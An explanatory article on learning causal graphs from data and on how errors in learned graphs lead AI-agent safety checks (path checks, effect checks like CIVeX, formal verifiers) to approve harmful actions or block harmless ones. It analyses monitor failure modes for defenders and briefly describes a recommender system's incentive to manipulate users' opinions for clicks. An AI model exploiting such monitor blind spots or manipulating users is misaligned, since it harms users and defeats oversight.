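# When learned causal graphs mislead safety checks on AI agents

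## Causal graphs and how they are learned from data

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Epidemiologists, economists and biologists use such graphs to work out the effects of a treatment, a price change or a disabled gene, often from data that didn't come from an experiment. Software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action can similarly use a causal graph of the agent's surroundings to calculate how the action would affect a quantity that has to stay within limits. Experts can draw the graph by hand. When there are too many variables or too few experts, an algorithm can infer the graph from recorded data. This is called causal discovery, and the result is a learned graph. Any errors in a learned graph can affect the safety checks that rely on it.

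### Observing and intervening

Most of the theory concerns directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. Every edge in a DAG is an arrow, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If the graph contains A → B, then A is a parent of B, and every variable reachable from A by following the arrows is a descendant of A.

Behind the graph stands a structural equation model: one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its parents and a random noise term. The market for petrol makes a small example, which Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, use to introduce such models. A household's income I affects the price P that it pays (richer households tend to live where petrol costs more) and also the quantity Q that it buys, and the price affects the quantity too. Measure everything as a deviation from its average, and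 suppose, with coefficients invented for the purpose, that

- I = e₁
- P = I + e₂
- Q = 4I − P + e₃

where the three noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. A change on the right-hand side changes the left, and never the other way round.

Half of the variation in price comes from income, so households that pay one unit above the average price have, on average, an income half a unit above the mean. They buy 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 unit more petrol than average. Anyone who looked only at the records would find that high prices go with high consumption.

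Suppose instead that a government sets the price one unit higher for everybody. This intervention, written do(P = 1), replaces the equation for P in the model with P = 1 and removes every arrow into P from the graph. Incomes do not change, and the average quantity falls by 1. So the expected quantity is +1 given that P = 1, but −1 given do(P = 1). Both values are correct, because the first applies when the price is only observed and the second when it is set.

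*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines P(Y = y | do(X = x)) as the frequency with which Y = y would occur if X = x were enforced uniformly over the population. Observational data alone cannot determine this frequency, however much of it there is. For example, Pearl notes that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Answering that question requires causal assumptions, which a causal graph states compactly.

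### How a graph constrains the data

In the petrol graph, income is a confounder of price and quantity because it influences both. A confounder that isn't measured is called a hidden confounder. Price is a mediator between income and quantity because part of income's influence on quantity passes through it. Income has a direct effect of 4 on quantity and an indirect effect of 1 × (−1) = −1 through price, so its total effect is 3.

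The remaining role, the collider, is less intuitive. A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path point into, like C in A → C ← B. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model of Hollywood in which talent T and approachability B are independent in the population, and celebrity C is their sum plus noise. Because T and B are independent, knowing how approachable someone is doesn't help predict their talent. Among equally famous people, though, the less approachable ones probably owe more of their fame to talent. If T, B and the noise are standard normal, the expected talent given B and C is (C − B)/2. Holding a collider fixed thus creates an association where no causal effect exists, whereas holding a confounder or a mediator fixed blocks an association.

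These facts combine into one rule for reading independences off a graph. Take any path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and let S be the set of variables that one holds fixed. S blocks the path in either of two cases:

- the path runs through a non-collider (a confounder or a mediator, say) that is in S;
- the path runs through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

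If S blocks every path between A and B, then S d-separates them, meaning that no path remains through which information about A could help us predict B.

Two assumptions connect this property of the drawing to the data. The Markov condition states that each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are fixed. Equivalently, whatever the graph d-separates is independent in the data. Faithfulness is the converse: every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, so no causal effects cancel out. If the direct effect of income on quantity were 1 instead of 4, the direct and indirect effects would add up to zero. Income and quantity would then be independent despite the arrow between them, and the distribution would be unfaithful to its graph. The usual defence of the assumption, which Chernozhukov and colleagues set out, is that exact cancellation takes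 a coincidence. If nature draws the coefficients from a continuous range, the unfaithful combinations have probability zero. (A stronger version, λ-strong-faithfulness, also requires every dependence that the graph allows to have a partial correlation larger than λ.)

### The PC algorithm

Under both assumptions, independences in the data provide information about the graph. The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991 and named after their first initials, was among the first methods to use this information. It also assumes causal sufficiency, which means that the data set includes every common cause of the measured variables, so there are no hidden confounders. Given all three assumptions, two variables share an edge if and only if no set of other variables makes them independent, so the algorithm looks for sets that do.

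Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, work through an example with four variables whose true graph is X → Z ← Y together with Z → W. For example, X could be a server's workload, Y the room temperature, Z the chip temperature and W the loudness of an overheating alarm. The algorithm receives only a table of readings.

1. Connect every variable to every other. Four variables give six edges, none of them with a direction yet.
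2. Test each pair with nothing held fixed. Workload and room temperature turn out to be independent, so the edge X – Y goes. The algorithm records that the empty set separated them.
3. Test the surviving pairs again with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. Once chip temperature is fixed, neither workload nor room temperature carries any further information about the alarm. The edges X – W and Y – W go, and the algorithm records {Z} as the separating set for each. No other pair separates, which leaves X – Z, Y – Z and Z – W.
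4. Find the colliders. Look at each chain of two edges whose ends share no edge, and check whether the middle variable belongs to the set that separated the ends. For X – Z – Y it does not, since X and Y were independent before anyone fixed Z. Had Z been a mediator or a common cause, X and Y would have been dependent until Z was fixed. So Z must be a collider, and the arrows are X → Z ← Y. For X – Z – W the middle variable does belong to the separating set, so Z is no collider there.
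5. Propagate the orientations. The edge Z – W still lacks an arrowhead. An arrow from W to Z would turn Z into a collider between X and W, which step 4 has excluded, so the arrow must run Z → W.

In this case the algorithm recovers the whole graph. Step 5 applies one of Meek's four rules, which orient as many edges as possible without creating a new collider of this kind or a cycle. Often some edges stay undirected. If the true graph is the chain A → B → C, the only independence is between A and C given B. The reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C imply exactly the same independence, so PC returns A – B – C without arrowheads. Its output represents an equivalence class, the set of graphs that observational data alone cannot distinguish.

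Everything in this procedure depends on the conditional independence test, the statistical test of whether two variables are unrelated once others are held fixed. For continuous data the common default is Fisher's Z test, according to Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. It starts from the partial correlation r: the correlation that remains between two variables after one subtracts from each whatever a linear regression on the fixed variables predicts. With n rows of data and k fixed variables, the test computes

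√(n − k − 3) · |arctanh r|

and compares the result with a cut-off from the normal distribution, 1.96 at the customary 5% level. With 1,000 rows and one fixed variable, the cut-off corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.062. Below that, the algorithm treats the pair as independent and deletes the edge. If the data are jointly Gaussian, zero partial correlation and conditional independence are the same thing. For categories or curved relationships, analysts substitute other tests and leave the rest of the algorithm as it is.

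The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has, so PC suits sparse graphs. Glymour and colleagues say it can handle sparse graphs with tens of thousands of variables, at least when each test takes little computation. In the original version, the order of the columns in the table can change the result. A later variant, PC-stable, avoids this by updating the lists of neighbours only after each round of tests.

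### Other families of methods

Score-based methods replace the separate tests with a single number per graph. The number rewards a graph for fitting the data and penalises it for extra arrows, and the method searches for the graph with the best one. The difficulty is the size of the search: there are 25 DAGs on three variables, 543 on four and more than 10¹⁸ on ten. Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, therefore starts from an empty graph, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same manner. With unlimited data it arrives at the same equivalence class as PC, under nearly the same assumptions, though on finite samples the two can disagree. Continuous-optimisation methods keep the idea of a score and drop the step-by-step search. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, gave every possible arrow among d variables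 a real-valued weight in a d × d matrix W, where a weight of zero means no arrow. An ordinary numerical optimiser then minimises the prediction error, plus a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, subject to the condition

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where W ∘ W is the matrix of squared weights and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The expression adds up all the routes that lead from a variable back to itself, each weighted by the strength of its arrows, so it equals zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. At the end the method sets all weights below a threshold to zero.

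Some methods can also orient edges that PC has to leave undirected, if we make assumptions about the form of the equations. For example, if the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, then fitting the effect as a function of the cause leaves residuals that are independent of the input, but fitting in the reverse direction generally does not. The same asymmetry appears in linear models with non-Gaussian noise, but disappears when everything is linear and Gaussian. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (Suhr, Xu and Vreeken, 2026) studies four families of methods for the nonlinear case. These are score-based search, continuous optimisation, score matching, which recovers a causal order from estimated derivatives of the data's log-density, and amortised discovery, in which a neural network trained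 on simulated data sets with known graphs outputs a graph for a new data set in a single pass.

### From a graph to an effect size

A causal graph shows whether X influences Y, but judging an action also requires knowing by how much. The graph also determines which statistical comparison correctly measures the size of that influence. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) develops a framework for deciding from the graph whether non-experimental data are enough to compute an effect.

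The most common recipe is backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry association that has nothing to do with what X does to Y. A set S of measured variables is sufficient for adjustment if it blocks every backdoor path and contains no descendant of X. The effect of an intervention then follows from observational data alone:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σₛ P(S = s) · E[Y | X = x, S = s].

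The formula averages the outcome at X = x within each group of cases that share the same S, then averages those results across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population.

The petrol graph has one backdoor path from price to quantity, P ← I → Q, and adjusting for income blocks it. Because the model is linear, we can adjust by regressing quantity on price and income together. The coefficient on price is then −1, the true effect of setting the price, whereas a regression on price alone gives +1. Both numbers come from the same data, and we need the graph to tell which one is the effect of raising the price. No arrow enters I, so a regression of quantity on income alone gives the total effect of income, 3. Adding price to that regression would hold the mediator fixed and give only the direct effect, 4.

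Adjusting for every available variable is not a safe default either. Chernozhukov and colleagues discuss a graph of Pearl's in which a variable C influences both X and Y, so one has to adjust for it. But C is also a common effect of two other variables, A and B. A also influences X through an intermediate variable, and B influences Y in the same way. Adjusting for C blocks the short backdoor path through it but opens a longer one, on which C is a collider. Adjusting for one more variable along the longer path blocks that path too. A simpler rule that works in any DAG is to adjust for the parents of X, which form a valid adjustment set if they have all been measured. A program that holds a learned graph can therefore look up the arrows into X, run one regression and report an effect size without any human judgement.

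### What has to be true

Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues note in *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) that the correctness proofs for PC and its descendants cover an idealised setting, in which all structural assumptions hold and every independence test gives the right answer. In these proofs, "correct" means only that the true graph is among those the output represents (*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, 2012). Other families of methods replace some assumptions with others. For instance, Zheng and colleagues cite results that least-squares scoring can work without faithfulness in linear models, but if the noise is Gaussian, finding the direction of the arrows depends on an extra condition, such as equal noise variance in every variable. Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test.

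For a graph from the PC algorithm to be right in this sense, the following must hold:

- The true structure is a DAG, with no feedback loops among the variables.
- The Markov condition holds, so that whatever the graph d-separates is independent.
- Faithfulness holds, so that there are no other independences.
- Causal sufficiency holds, so that there are no hidden confounders.
- The rows of data are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and no selection bias governs which cases enter the data set.
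- Every conditional independence test reaches the correct verdict. The proofs secure this by assuming an unlimited sample and a test that suits the kind of data.

An effect size computed from the graph needs three things more:

- The output settles enough of the arrows around X to fix a valid adjustment set, and the data include every variable in that set.
- The value of X in question actually occurs in every group that the adjustment compares.
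- The regression has the right form, so that a straight line, for example, is not standing in for a curve.

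## How a safety check uses a causal graph

Many safety checks sit between an agent and its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each tool call before it runs, computes the state the call would lead to, and compares that state with a policy. If the state violates the policy, the monitor blocks the call and returns feedback the agent can use to try something else. Computing the next state is easy when the call deletes a file or changes a permission, because the software's rules determine the result. Predicting whether a price change will drive customers away is much harder, and requires a model of cause and effect, such as a causal graph.

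The protected variable is the quantity that the check has to keep within limits. A check can give a false pass, which approves a harmful action, or a false alarm, which blocks a harmless one. How a wrong graph causes either mistake depends on how the check uses the arrows.

### Path checks

A path check searches a causal graph for a route along the arrows from the variable that the action sets to the protected variable. If there is no route, the action cannot change the protected variable, whatever the equations behind the arrows, and the check approves the action. If there is a route, the check blocks the action or refers it to a person. The check needs no data beyond the graph.

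The most developed use of this idea is analysing incentives with causal influence diagrams, causal graphs where some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its utilities, the quantities its policy maximises. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses only the arrows in these diagrams to work out which actions could benefit an optimal agent. In one example, a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, the opinions influence the clicks, and the system maximises clicks. If the system could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions, it has what Carey calls an instrumental control incentive on them. Carey proves that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable W if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through W to a utility. The path posts → opinions → clicks meets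 this condition, so the incentive is possible.

Carey's remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that the user would have made after seeing posts that don't change opinions. This removes the path from the user's actual opinions to the reward, but the posts it actually shows can still shift opinions as a side effect. Carey has a separate criterion for side effects, which requires only that the variable and some utility both be descendants of the decision.

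Under these criteria, a missing path rules out an incentive, but an existing path shows only that some set of equations on the graph would produce one. Carey also notes that the criteria don't measure an incentive's strength. A path check has the same weakness. In a densely connected system, almost every action has some path to the protected variable, so the check would block nearly everything.

The answer also depends on arrows that may be impossible to infer from data. Carey gives an example in which a decision D is 0 or 1, W copies D, and the utility is U = W + D. In a rival model, U = 2D and there is no arrow from W to U. Since W always equals D, both models generate identical data under every policy the agent could follow, but the agent can gain by controlling W only in the first. A second pair of models differs in the direction of one arrow. Either W copies Y or Y copies W, and U =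 W + D in both. The data are again identical under every policy, but setting Y from outside changes the utility only in the model where W copies Y.

Carey therefore assumes that somebody knows the causal structure. This assumption is reasonable when the relevant arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective, but it is much stronger when an algorithm inferred the graph from logs.

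### Effect checks

An effect check takes the graph, a data set, a threshold and a tolerated error rate α. It uses the graph to choose an adjustment set, estimates the action's effect on the protected variable, and computes a pessimistic confidence bound for that effect. It approves the action only if the bound is on the safe side of the threshold.

Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, builds such a check for language agents that call tools. The name stands for Causal Intervention Verifier. For an action that would change the state of the system, it returns one of four verdicts:

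- EXECUTE, if the graph allows an estimate from existing data, the lower confidence bound reaches the threshold and the action's cost is within its limit.
- REJECT, if the graph allows an estimate but the bound falls short or the cost is too high.
- EXPERIMENT, if the graph does not allow an estimate, but the action is cheap and reversible enough for a randomised trial.
- ABSTAIN, if the graph does not allow an estimate and a trial would be too costly or irreversible.

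In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes to add an index to a database table, and the outcome is the delay this saves, in milliseconds. The graph has arrows from query volume and write volume to both the index and the delay. Adjusting for the two volumes blocks every backdoor path, so the verifier runs a regression that includes them. The estimate is +3.10, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of +2.85. The lower bound is above the threshold of 0 and the cost of 0.05 is below its limit of 0.5, so the verdict is EXECUTE. The verifier also issues a certificate that records the graph, the assumptions, the adjustment set, the estimate and a fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can replay the decision.

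If the graph also has a double-headed arrow between the index and the delay, the usual mark for a hidden confounder, no adjustment for measured variables can remove the confounder's influence. The verdict then changes to EXPERIMENT, or to ABSTAIN if a trial is too costly or irreversible. Adding this one arrow changes whether the agent may go ahead, even though the data set is the same.

Rovai proves that the probability of the verifier returning EXECUTE for a harmful action is at most α. The verifier returns EXECUTE only if the lower bound on the action's effect is at least zero. If the true effect is negative, that bound must be above the true effect, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid 95% bound. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that treating one case does not affect another, that both options occur in every group the adjustment compares, and that the confidence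 bound has its stated coverage. It limits how often harmful actions pass, not the share of approved actions that are harmful. If 1,000 actions were proposed and all were harmful, up to 50 could be expected to pass, and every approved action would be harmful.

### What the CIVeX results depend on

Rovai tests the verifier on Causal-ToolBench, which has 1,890 simulated cases covering six kinds of operation, such as restarting a service, migrating data or clearing a cache. A structural equation model generates each case, so the true effect of the action is known, and roughly half the actions are harmful. In 1,050 cases, any hidden confounder is weak. In the other 840, which Rovai calls adversarial, a hidden confounder is strong enough to reverse the association in the logs, so harmful actions look beneficial and vice versa. Figures below are shares of all cases in the group.

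| Method | Weak confounding: false / correct executions | Strong confounding: false / correct executions |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | 0% / 49.7% | 0% / 54.5% |
| CIVeX | 0% / 29.6% | 0% / 39.4% |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% / 20.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Gate that relies on the observed association | 0% / 49.7% | 28.3% / 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0.2% / 29.6% | 0% / 20.0% |
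| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 2.3% / 28.2% | 1.0% / 28.0% |

The gate that relies on association matches the oracle when confounding is weak but fails badly when it is strong. CIVeX makes no false executions in either group, but under strong confounding it approves nothing without experiments. All of its correct executions there come from a randomised trial that the simulator supplies and that Rovai describes as idealised. CIVeX can recognise when a trial is necessary because the graph it receives marks the hidden confounder. The table's count of zero false executions is good evidence that the procedure works with a correct graph. CIVeX does not learn its graph, and Rovai leaves obtaining a correct one to domain experts, validation against experiments and monitoring for drift.

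In one test, Rovai alters the graph by replacing some or all of the measured confounders with double-headed arrows, as if nobody had measured them. On 750 cases per setting, replacing a quarter of the confounders changes nothing. Replacing half or all of them reduces correct executions from 32.4% to 17.9%, and there are still no false executions. This is reassuring about graphs that treat measured confounders as unmeasured, but the test does not cover the opposite error, where a real confounder has no mark in the graph.

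The petrol market from the previous section shows the effect of that error. Suppose an agent proposes to raise the price by one unit, and the check must ensure that the quantity sold does not fall. If the graph omits income, the program finds no backdoor path and regresses quantity on price alone, which gives +1 instead of the true −1. With 10,000 households, the standard error is about 0.02, so the lower bound is roughly +0.97 and the check approves the action. A larger sample would only move the bound closer to the wrong estimate, because the bound accounts for uncertainty from limited data but not for uncertainty about the graph.

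CIVeX made no false executions in 1,890 cases with truthful graphs. If each case counts as an independent trial, the true rate of false executions is probably below 0.16%. Rovai recommends counting the seven random seeds that generated the cases instead, which raises the limit to 43%. On a separate data set, which combines real records from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, CIVeX made 10 false executions in 7,470 cases. The graph for that data set came from established practice in the research literature, with all 25 background variables treated as measured confounders.

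### Proofs relative to a world model

A verifier in the stricter sense of formal methods produces a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build AI safety on such proofs. Their scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
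- a verifier, which takes both, together with the AI system or one of its outputs, and returns a proof that the specification holds or an upper bound on the probability that it fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Such a guarantee can cover many steps and consequences, whereas an effect check handles one action and one outcome. The guarantee still holds only relative to the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Probabilistic causal models, including those generated with the help of machine learning, reach level 3 if human experts have fully audited them. A learned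 graph that goes straight from the algorithm into the verifier does not meet this condition.

They also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply has some merit, because an expert who reads a causal graph can remove an absurd arrow, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network. But a confounder that nobody has thought of won't appear in the graph, so the expert will see nothing to object to.

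A simple correction suggested for model error assumes that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A proven property should then hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 37%. The formula suits errors that occur independently at each step, but an arrow missing from the causal graph is missing at every step. The proof may then not apply at any step, whereas with a correct graph it holds however long the run is.

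Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, initially directed by Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the programme meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before choosing teams for its second phase and decided to broaden the toolkit for modelling and proof instead.

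In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that £18 million was moved to tooling and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where the programme's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Much of that work uses the code itself as the model, so there is no causal graph to learn. Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in fields with uncertain causal structure, such as epidemiology and ecology.

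The programme also plans run-time monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. These would catch some wrong graphs but miss others. For example, in the petrol market, a model that predicts higher sales at higher prices fits every observation until somebody intervenes to set the price.

### Which graph errors cause which mistakes

Four kinds of error matter here: the graph may omit an arrow, include one that doesn't belong, reverse one, or fail to mark a hidden confounder. The table shows the consequences of each, which follow from how the checks work. It assumes that the rest of the graph is correct and that the effect check adjusts for the parents of the action variable.

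| Error in the graph | Path check | Effect check | Verifier with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | False pass, if no other route to the protected variable remains | False pass or false alarm, if the arrow ran from a confounder into the action | False pass, if the model lacks a route to harm; either mistake, if it lacks a confounder's arrow |
| Extra arrow | False alarm, if it completes a route | No bias, but possibly a wider interval and so more false alarms | False alarm, if the proof no longer goes through |
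| Reversed arrow | Either mistake | Either mistake | Either mistake |
| Unmarked hidden confounder | No change, as long as the arrows are right | Either mistake | Either mistake |

Missing arrows are the main danger for a path check, because it passes an action when it finds no path to the protected variable. For an effect check, the harm depends more on which arrow is missing. If the arrow from income to price is missing, the program leaves income out of the regression and certifies an effect of +1 instead of −1. If the arrow from income to quantity is missing, the result doesn't change, because income is still a parent of price and the program still adjusts for it. A missing arrow between the action and the protected variable also does no harm if the program estimates the effect anyway. But some programs may skip the estimate and report zero when they find no path, which leads to the same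 false passes as a path check.

An extra arrow cannot bias an effect check. Every path in the true graph also exists in the graph with the extra arrow, so an adjustment set that blocks all backdoor paths in the larger graph also blocks them in the true one. The estimate is less precise, though, because the regression may include a variable it does not need. Builders of safety checks therefore have a reason to keep doubtful arrows, but the PC algorithm by default deletes an edge whenever a test fails to detect a dependence.

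Reversed arrows can cause errors in both directions. If income → price is reversed, income looks like a consequence of price, so the program doesn't adjust for it and again certifies +1. If the action is a change in income, the same reversal makes price look like a cause of income, so the program adjusts for price and reports an effect of 4 instead of the true total of 3. In a path check, reversing one arrow in the only chain from the action to the protected variable breaks that route and produces a false pass. Reversing an arrow that points into the action can add a route that doesn't really exist.

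A hidden confounder adds no directed path, so a path check still works if the graph's arrows are correct. But the arrows in a learned graph may well be wrong. Discovery algorithms that assume causal sufficiency (no hidden confounders) tend to draw an arrow between two variables that are associated because a hidden confounder affects both.

### Assuming that the errors are few

A safety check can get a guarantee from an imperfect graph by assuming a limit on how wrong the graph is. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) does this for a system that responds to attacks on computer networks. The system learns a causal graph from logs and network measurements with PC or with FCI, a related algorithm that allows for hidden confounders. It then compiles the graph into a roadmap of investigation stages, from the first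 alert through evidence gathering to containment. The agent can take an action only if the roadmap has an arrow for it. This rule is meant to prevent drastic steps, such as disconnecting a machine, before the evidence supports them.

An arrow in the roadmap permits a step, whereas a path check treats an arrow as a warning. Wrong arrows therefore have the opposite effects here. An extra arrow allows a step that should be off limits, and a missing arrow blocks a step the defender needs.

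Zhang and colleagues allow for errors in the learned graph, but assume that its edge-level error rate is at most some ε and that the errors affect only a limited fraction of the possible combinations of state and action. Their main theorem is that if the probability of the agent following an arrow that the true graph lacks never exceeds ρ at any step, the expected number of such steps in a run of length T is at most ρT. With ρ = 0.01 and T = 100, the agent follows such an arrow at most once on average.

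The theorem is correct, but its proof does little more than add up ρ, which it assumes rather than derives from ε. The two can differ widely, because ε depends on how many arrows are wrong, while ρ depends on which arrows the agent uses. An agent trained to maximise reward may take one faulty shortcut in every run, even if 99% of the roadmap is right. The theorem also leaves out missing arrows, so an attack that succeeds because the roadmap blocked the correct response does not count as a violation. Zhang and colleagues call the result conditional on the quality of the learned model and say that it is not a global safety proof.

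The significance level of the independence tests, the correctness proofs for PC, and the system's success at detecting attacks do not justify a particular value of ε. The significance level, which the system sets between 0.01 and 0.05, limits how often a single test detects a dependence where none exists, but not how often a test misses a real dependence and deletes the arrow. (The paper's summary of its settings swaps the names of these two errors.) The correctness proofs assume that every test gives the right answer. The system's false-positive rate of 1.8%, against 8.4% for the best of three competing methods, measures how well it separates attacks from normal traffic, which it could do well even with many wrong arrows.

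Experiments on the system itself would be a sounder basis. If engineers tested the graph by intervening on 300 randomly chosen pairs of variables and found no mistakes, they could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Such a sample would be hard to get in a live network, where many variables are impossible or unsafe to set. Even with a 1% error rate, a graph of 50 variables could be wrong about roughly 12 of its 1,225 pairs, and one missing arrow is enough for a false pass.

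### From a 5% certificate to a 35% bound

For an effect check, what matters is whether the graph is right about the action at hand. "Right" can mean something weaker than "correct in every arrow": it is enough that the graph leads to a valid adjustment set. Any harmful action that passes then does so either with a right graph or with a wrong one:

P(pass and harmful) = P(pass, harmful, graph right) + P(pass, harmful, graph wrong).

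If the graph is right, the check computes a valid confidence bound, and a harmful action can pass only if that bound misses the true effect. This happens with probability at most α. About the second term we know only that it cannot exceed the probability that the graph is wrong. Therefore

P(pass and harmful) ≤ α + P(graph wrong).

With a 5% certificate and a graph that is right with probability 0.7, the error bound is 0.05 + 0.30 = 35%. It falls to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.30 = 33.5% if the confidence bound keeps its 5% error rate among the cases where the graph is right. One way to ensure this is to learn the graph from one half of the data and estimate the effect from the other. If the same data are used for both, the random fluctuations that distort the estimate may also affect whether the algorithm finds the right graph, so only the 35% bound can be relied on.

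Stricter statistics barely help, since lowering α from 5% to 0.1% only reduces the bound from 35% to 30.1%. A probability of 0.7 is not especially pessimistic for a learned graph. If the adjustment depends on ten arrows, and each is independently right with probability 0.965, all ten are right with probability 0.7.

The bound is a worst case because it counts every wrong graph as a false pass, though some wrong graphs cause false alarms and others change nothing. Tightening it would require knowing how often wrong graphs cause false passes, which depends on the system and on the actions the agent proposes. The 35% bound also applies to all proposed actions, and it is weaker when applied only to approved ones. If the check approves 40% of proposed actions, up to 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, of the approved actions could be harmful.

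Statistical theory supplies α, which is a frequency over repeated samples from the same system. The probability that the graph is wrong has to come from the algorithm's record on comparable systems or from somebody's judgement. Requiring several candidate graphs to clear the threshold, as Rovai's rules allow, replaces that second probability with the probability that all of them are wrong.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats the same uncertainty more systematically. It starts from many theories of the world, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities on the data. It then uses them to derive upper limits on the harm predicted by the true theory, without knowing which theory is true. Trusting whichever theory predicts the most harm would be safest, but with enough theories, at least one would predict harm from almost any action. For causal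 graphs, the method requires that the theories considered include the true graph, with any hidden confounders, and that the data distinguish the candidates. If two graphs fit every possible observation equally well, updating leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

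## Effects too weak or too nearly cancelled for the data to show

Suppose that an agent sends jobs to a group of servers. A is the number of jobs it sends per minute. An autoscaler, a program that switches on servers when work arrives, responds by adding capacity M. The protected variable H is the delay that users experience. Measure everything as a deviation from its average, and let

- A = e₁
- M = 0.8A + e₂
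- H = 0.5A − 0.6M + e₃

where the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. (The coefficients are again invented.) Each extra unit of A lengthens the delay by 0.5 directly. It also brings in 0.8 units of capacity, which shorten the delay by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The total effect of A on H is the difference, 0.02.

H has a variance of about 1.36, so the correlation between A and H is 0.02/√1.36, or about 0.017. With 1,000 rows of data, Fisher's Z test at the 5% level misses a correlation this small about 92% of the time. Detecting it with a probability of 80% would take about 27,000 rows. Raising the significance level to 20% only lowers the miss rate with 1,000 rows to 74%, and the test then wrongly rejects independence in one out of five cases where it holds.

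When the test misses the dependence between A and H, the PC algorithm deletes the edge A – H and records that the empty set separated the pair. The other two edges are easy to find, because the correlation is 0.62 between A and M and −0.39 between M and H. That leaves the chain A – M – H. Since M isn't in the set that separated A from H, the algorithm makes M a collider and returns A → M ← H.

The data do not contradict this graph. It implies that A and H are independent, and the test found no dependence. It also implies that A and H become dependent when M is held fixed, because M is a collider that both of them cause, and their partial correlation given M is 0.36. In the true model, this correlation comes from the direct effect of the jobs on the delay, which becomes detectable when the capacity is held fixed. Faltenbacher and colleagues construct an exact version of this case, with coefficients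 of 1, 2 and −2, and show that PC's wrong output agrees with every test the algorithm ran.

With unlimited data, PC would keep all three edges but could not orient any of them, so a path check would have to allow for a route from A to H. The missed dependence therefore produces a graph that looks more informative than the correct output.

A path check that uses A → M ← H finds no route from A to H, so it approves any change in the number of jobs. This does little harm while the autoscaler works, because the delay rises by only 0.02 per unit of A. If the autoscaler reaches its limit, or an engineer freezes it for maintenance, M stays fixed and the effect of A becomes 0.5, 25 times as large. The reversed arrow between M and H can do harm immediately, because the learned graph has no route from M to H. The check would therefore also approve removing one unit of capacity to save money, which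 would lengthen the delay by 0.6.

An effect check handles A better. It finds no arrow into A, so it regresses H on A alone, and with 1,000 rows its estimate is usually within about 0.07 of the true effect of 0.02. The estimate correctly describes what A does while the autoscaler responds as usual, but it doesn't show what A does when the autoscaler stops responding.

### When the order of the variables is known

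The algorithm goes wrong here partly because it isn't given the order of the variables. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that when the order is known, finding a three-variable graph becomes an ordinary estimation problem. If we know that A comes before M and M before H, arrows can run only from earlier variables to later ones, and three correlation tests are enough: A with M, M with H given A, and A with H given M. Each correlation is zero only if the coefficient on the corresponding arrow is zero, so an indirect path can no longer hide a direct effect by cancelling it.

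The partial correlation between A and H given M is 0.36, as before. With 1,000 rows, the test statistic is about 12, against a cut-off of 1.96, and about 60 rows would be enough for 80% power. The order also determines the direction of all three arrows, so a path check finds the route from jobs to delay. With more variables, one tests each pair while holding fixed every other variable that comes before the later of the two in the order, which takes 45 tests for ten variables.

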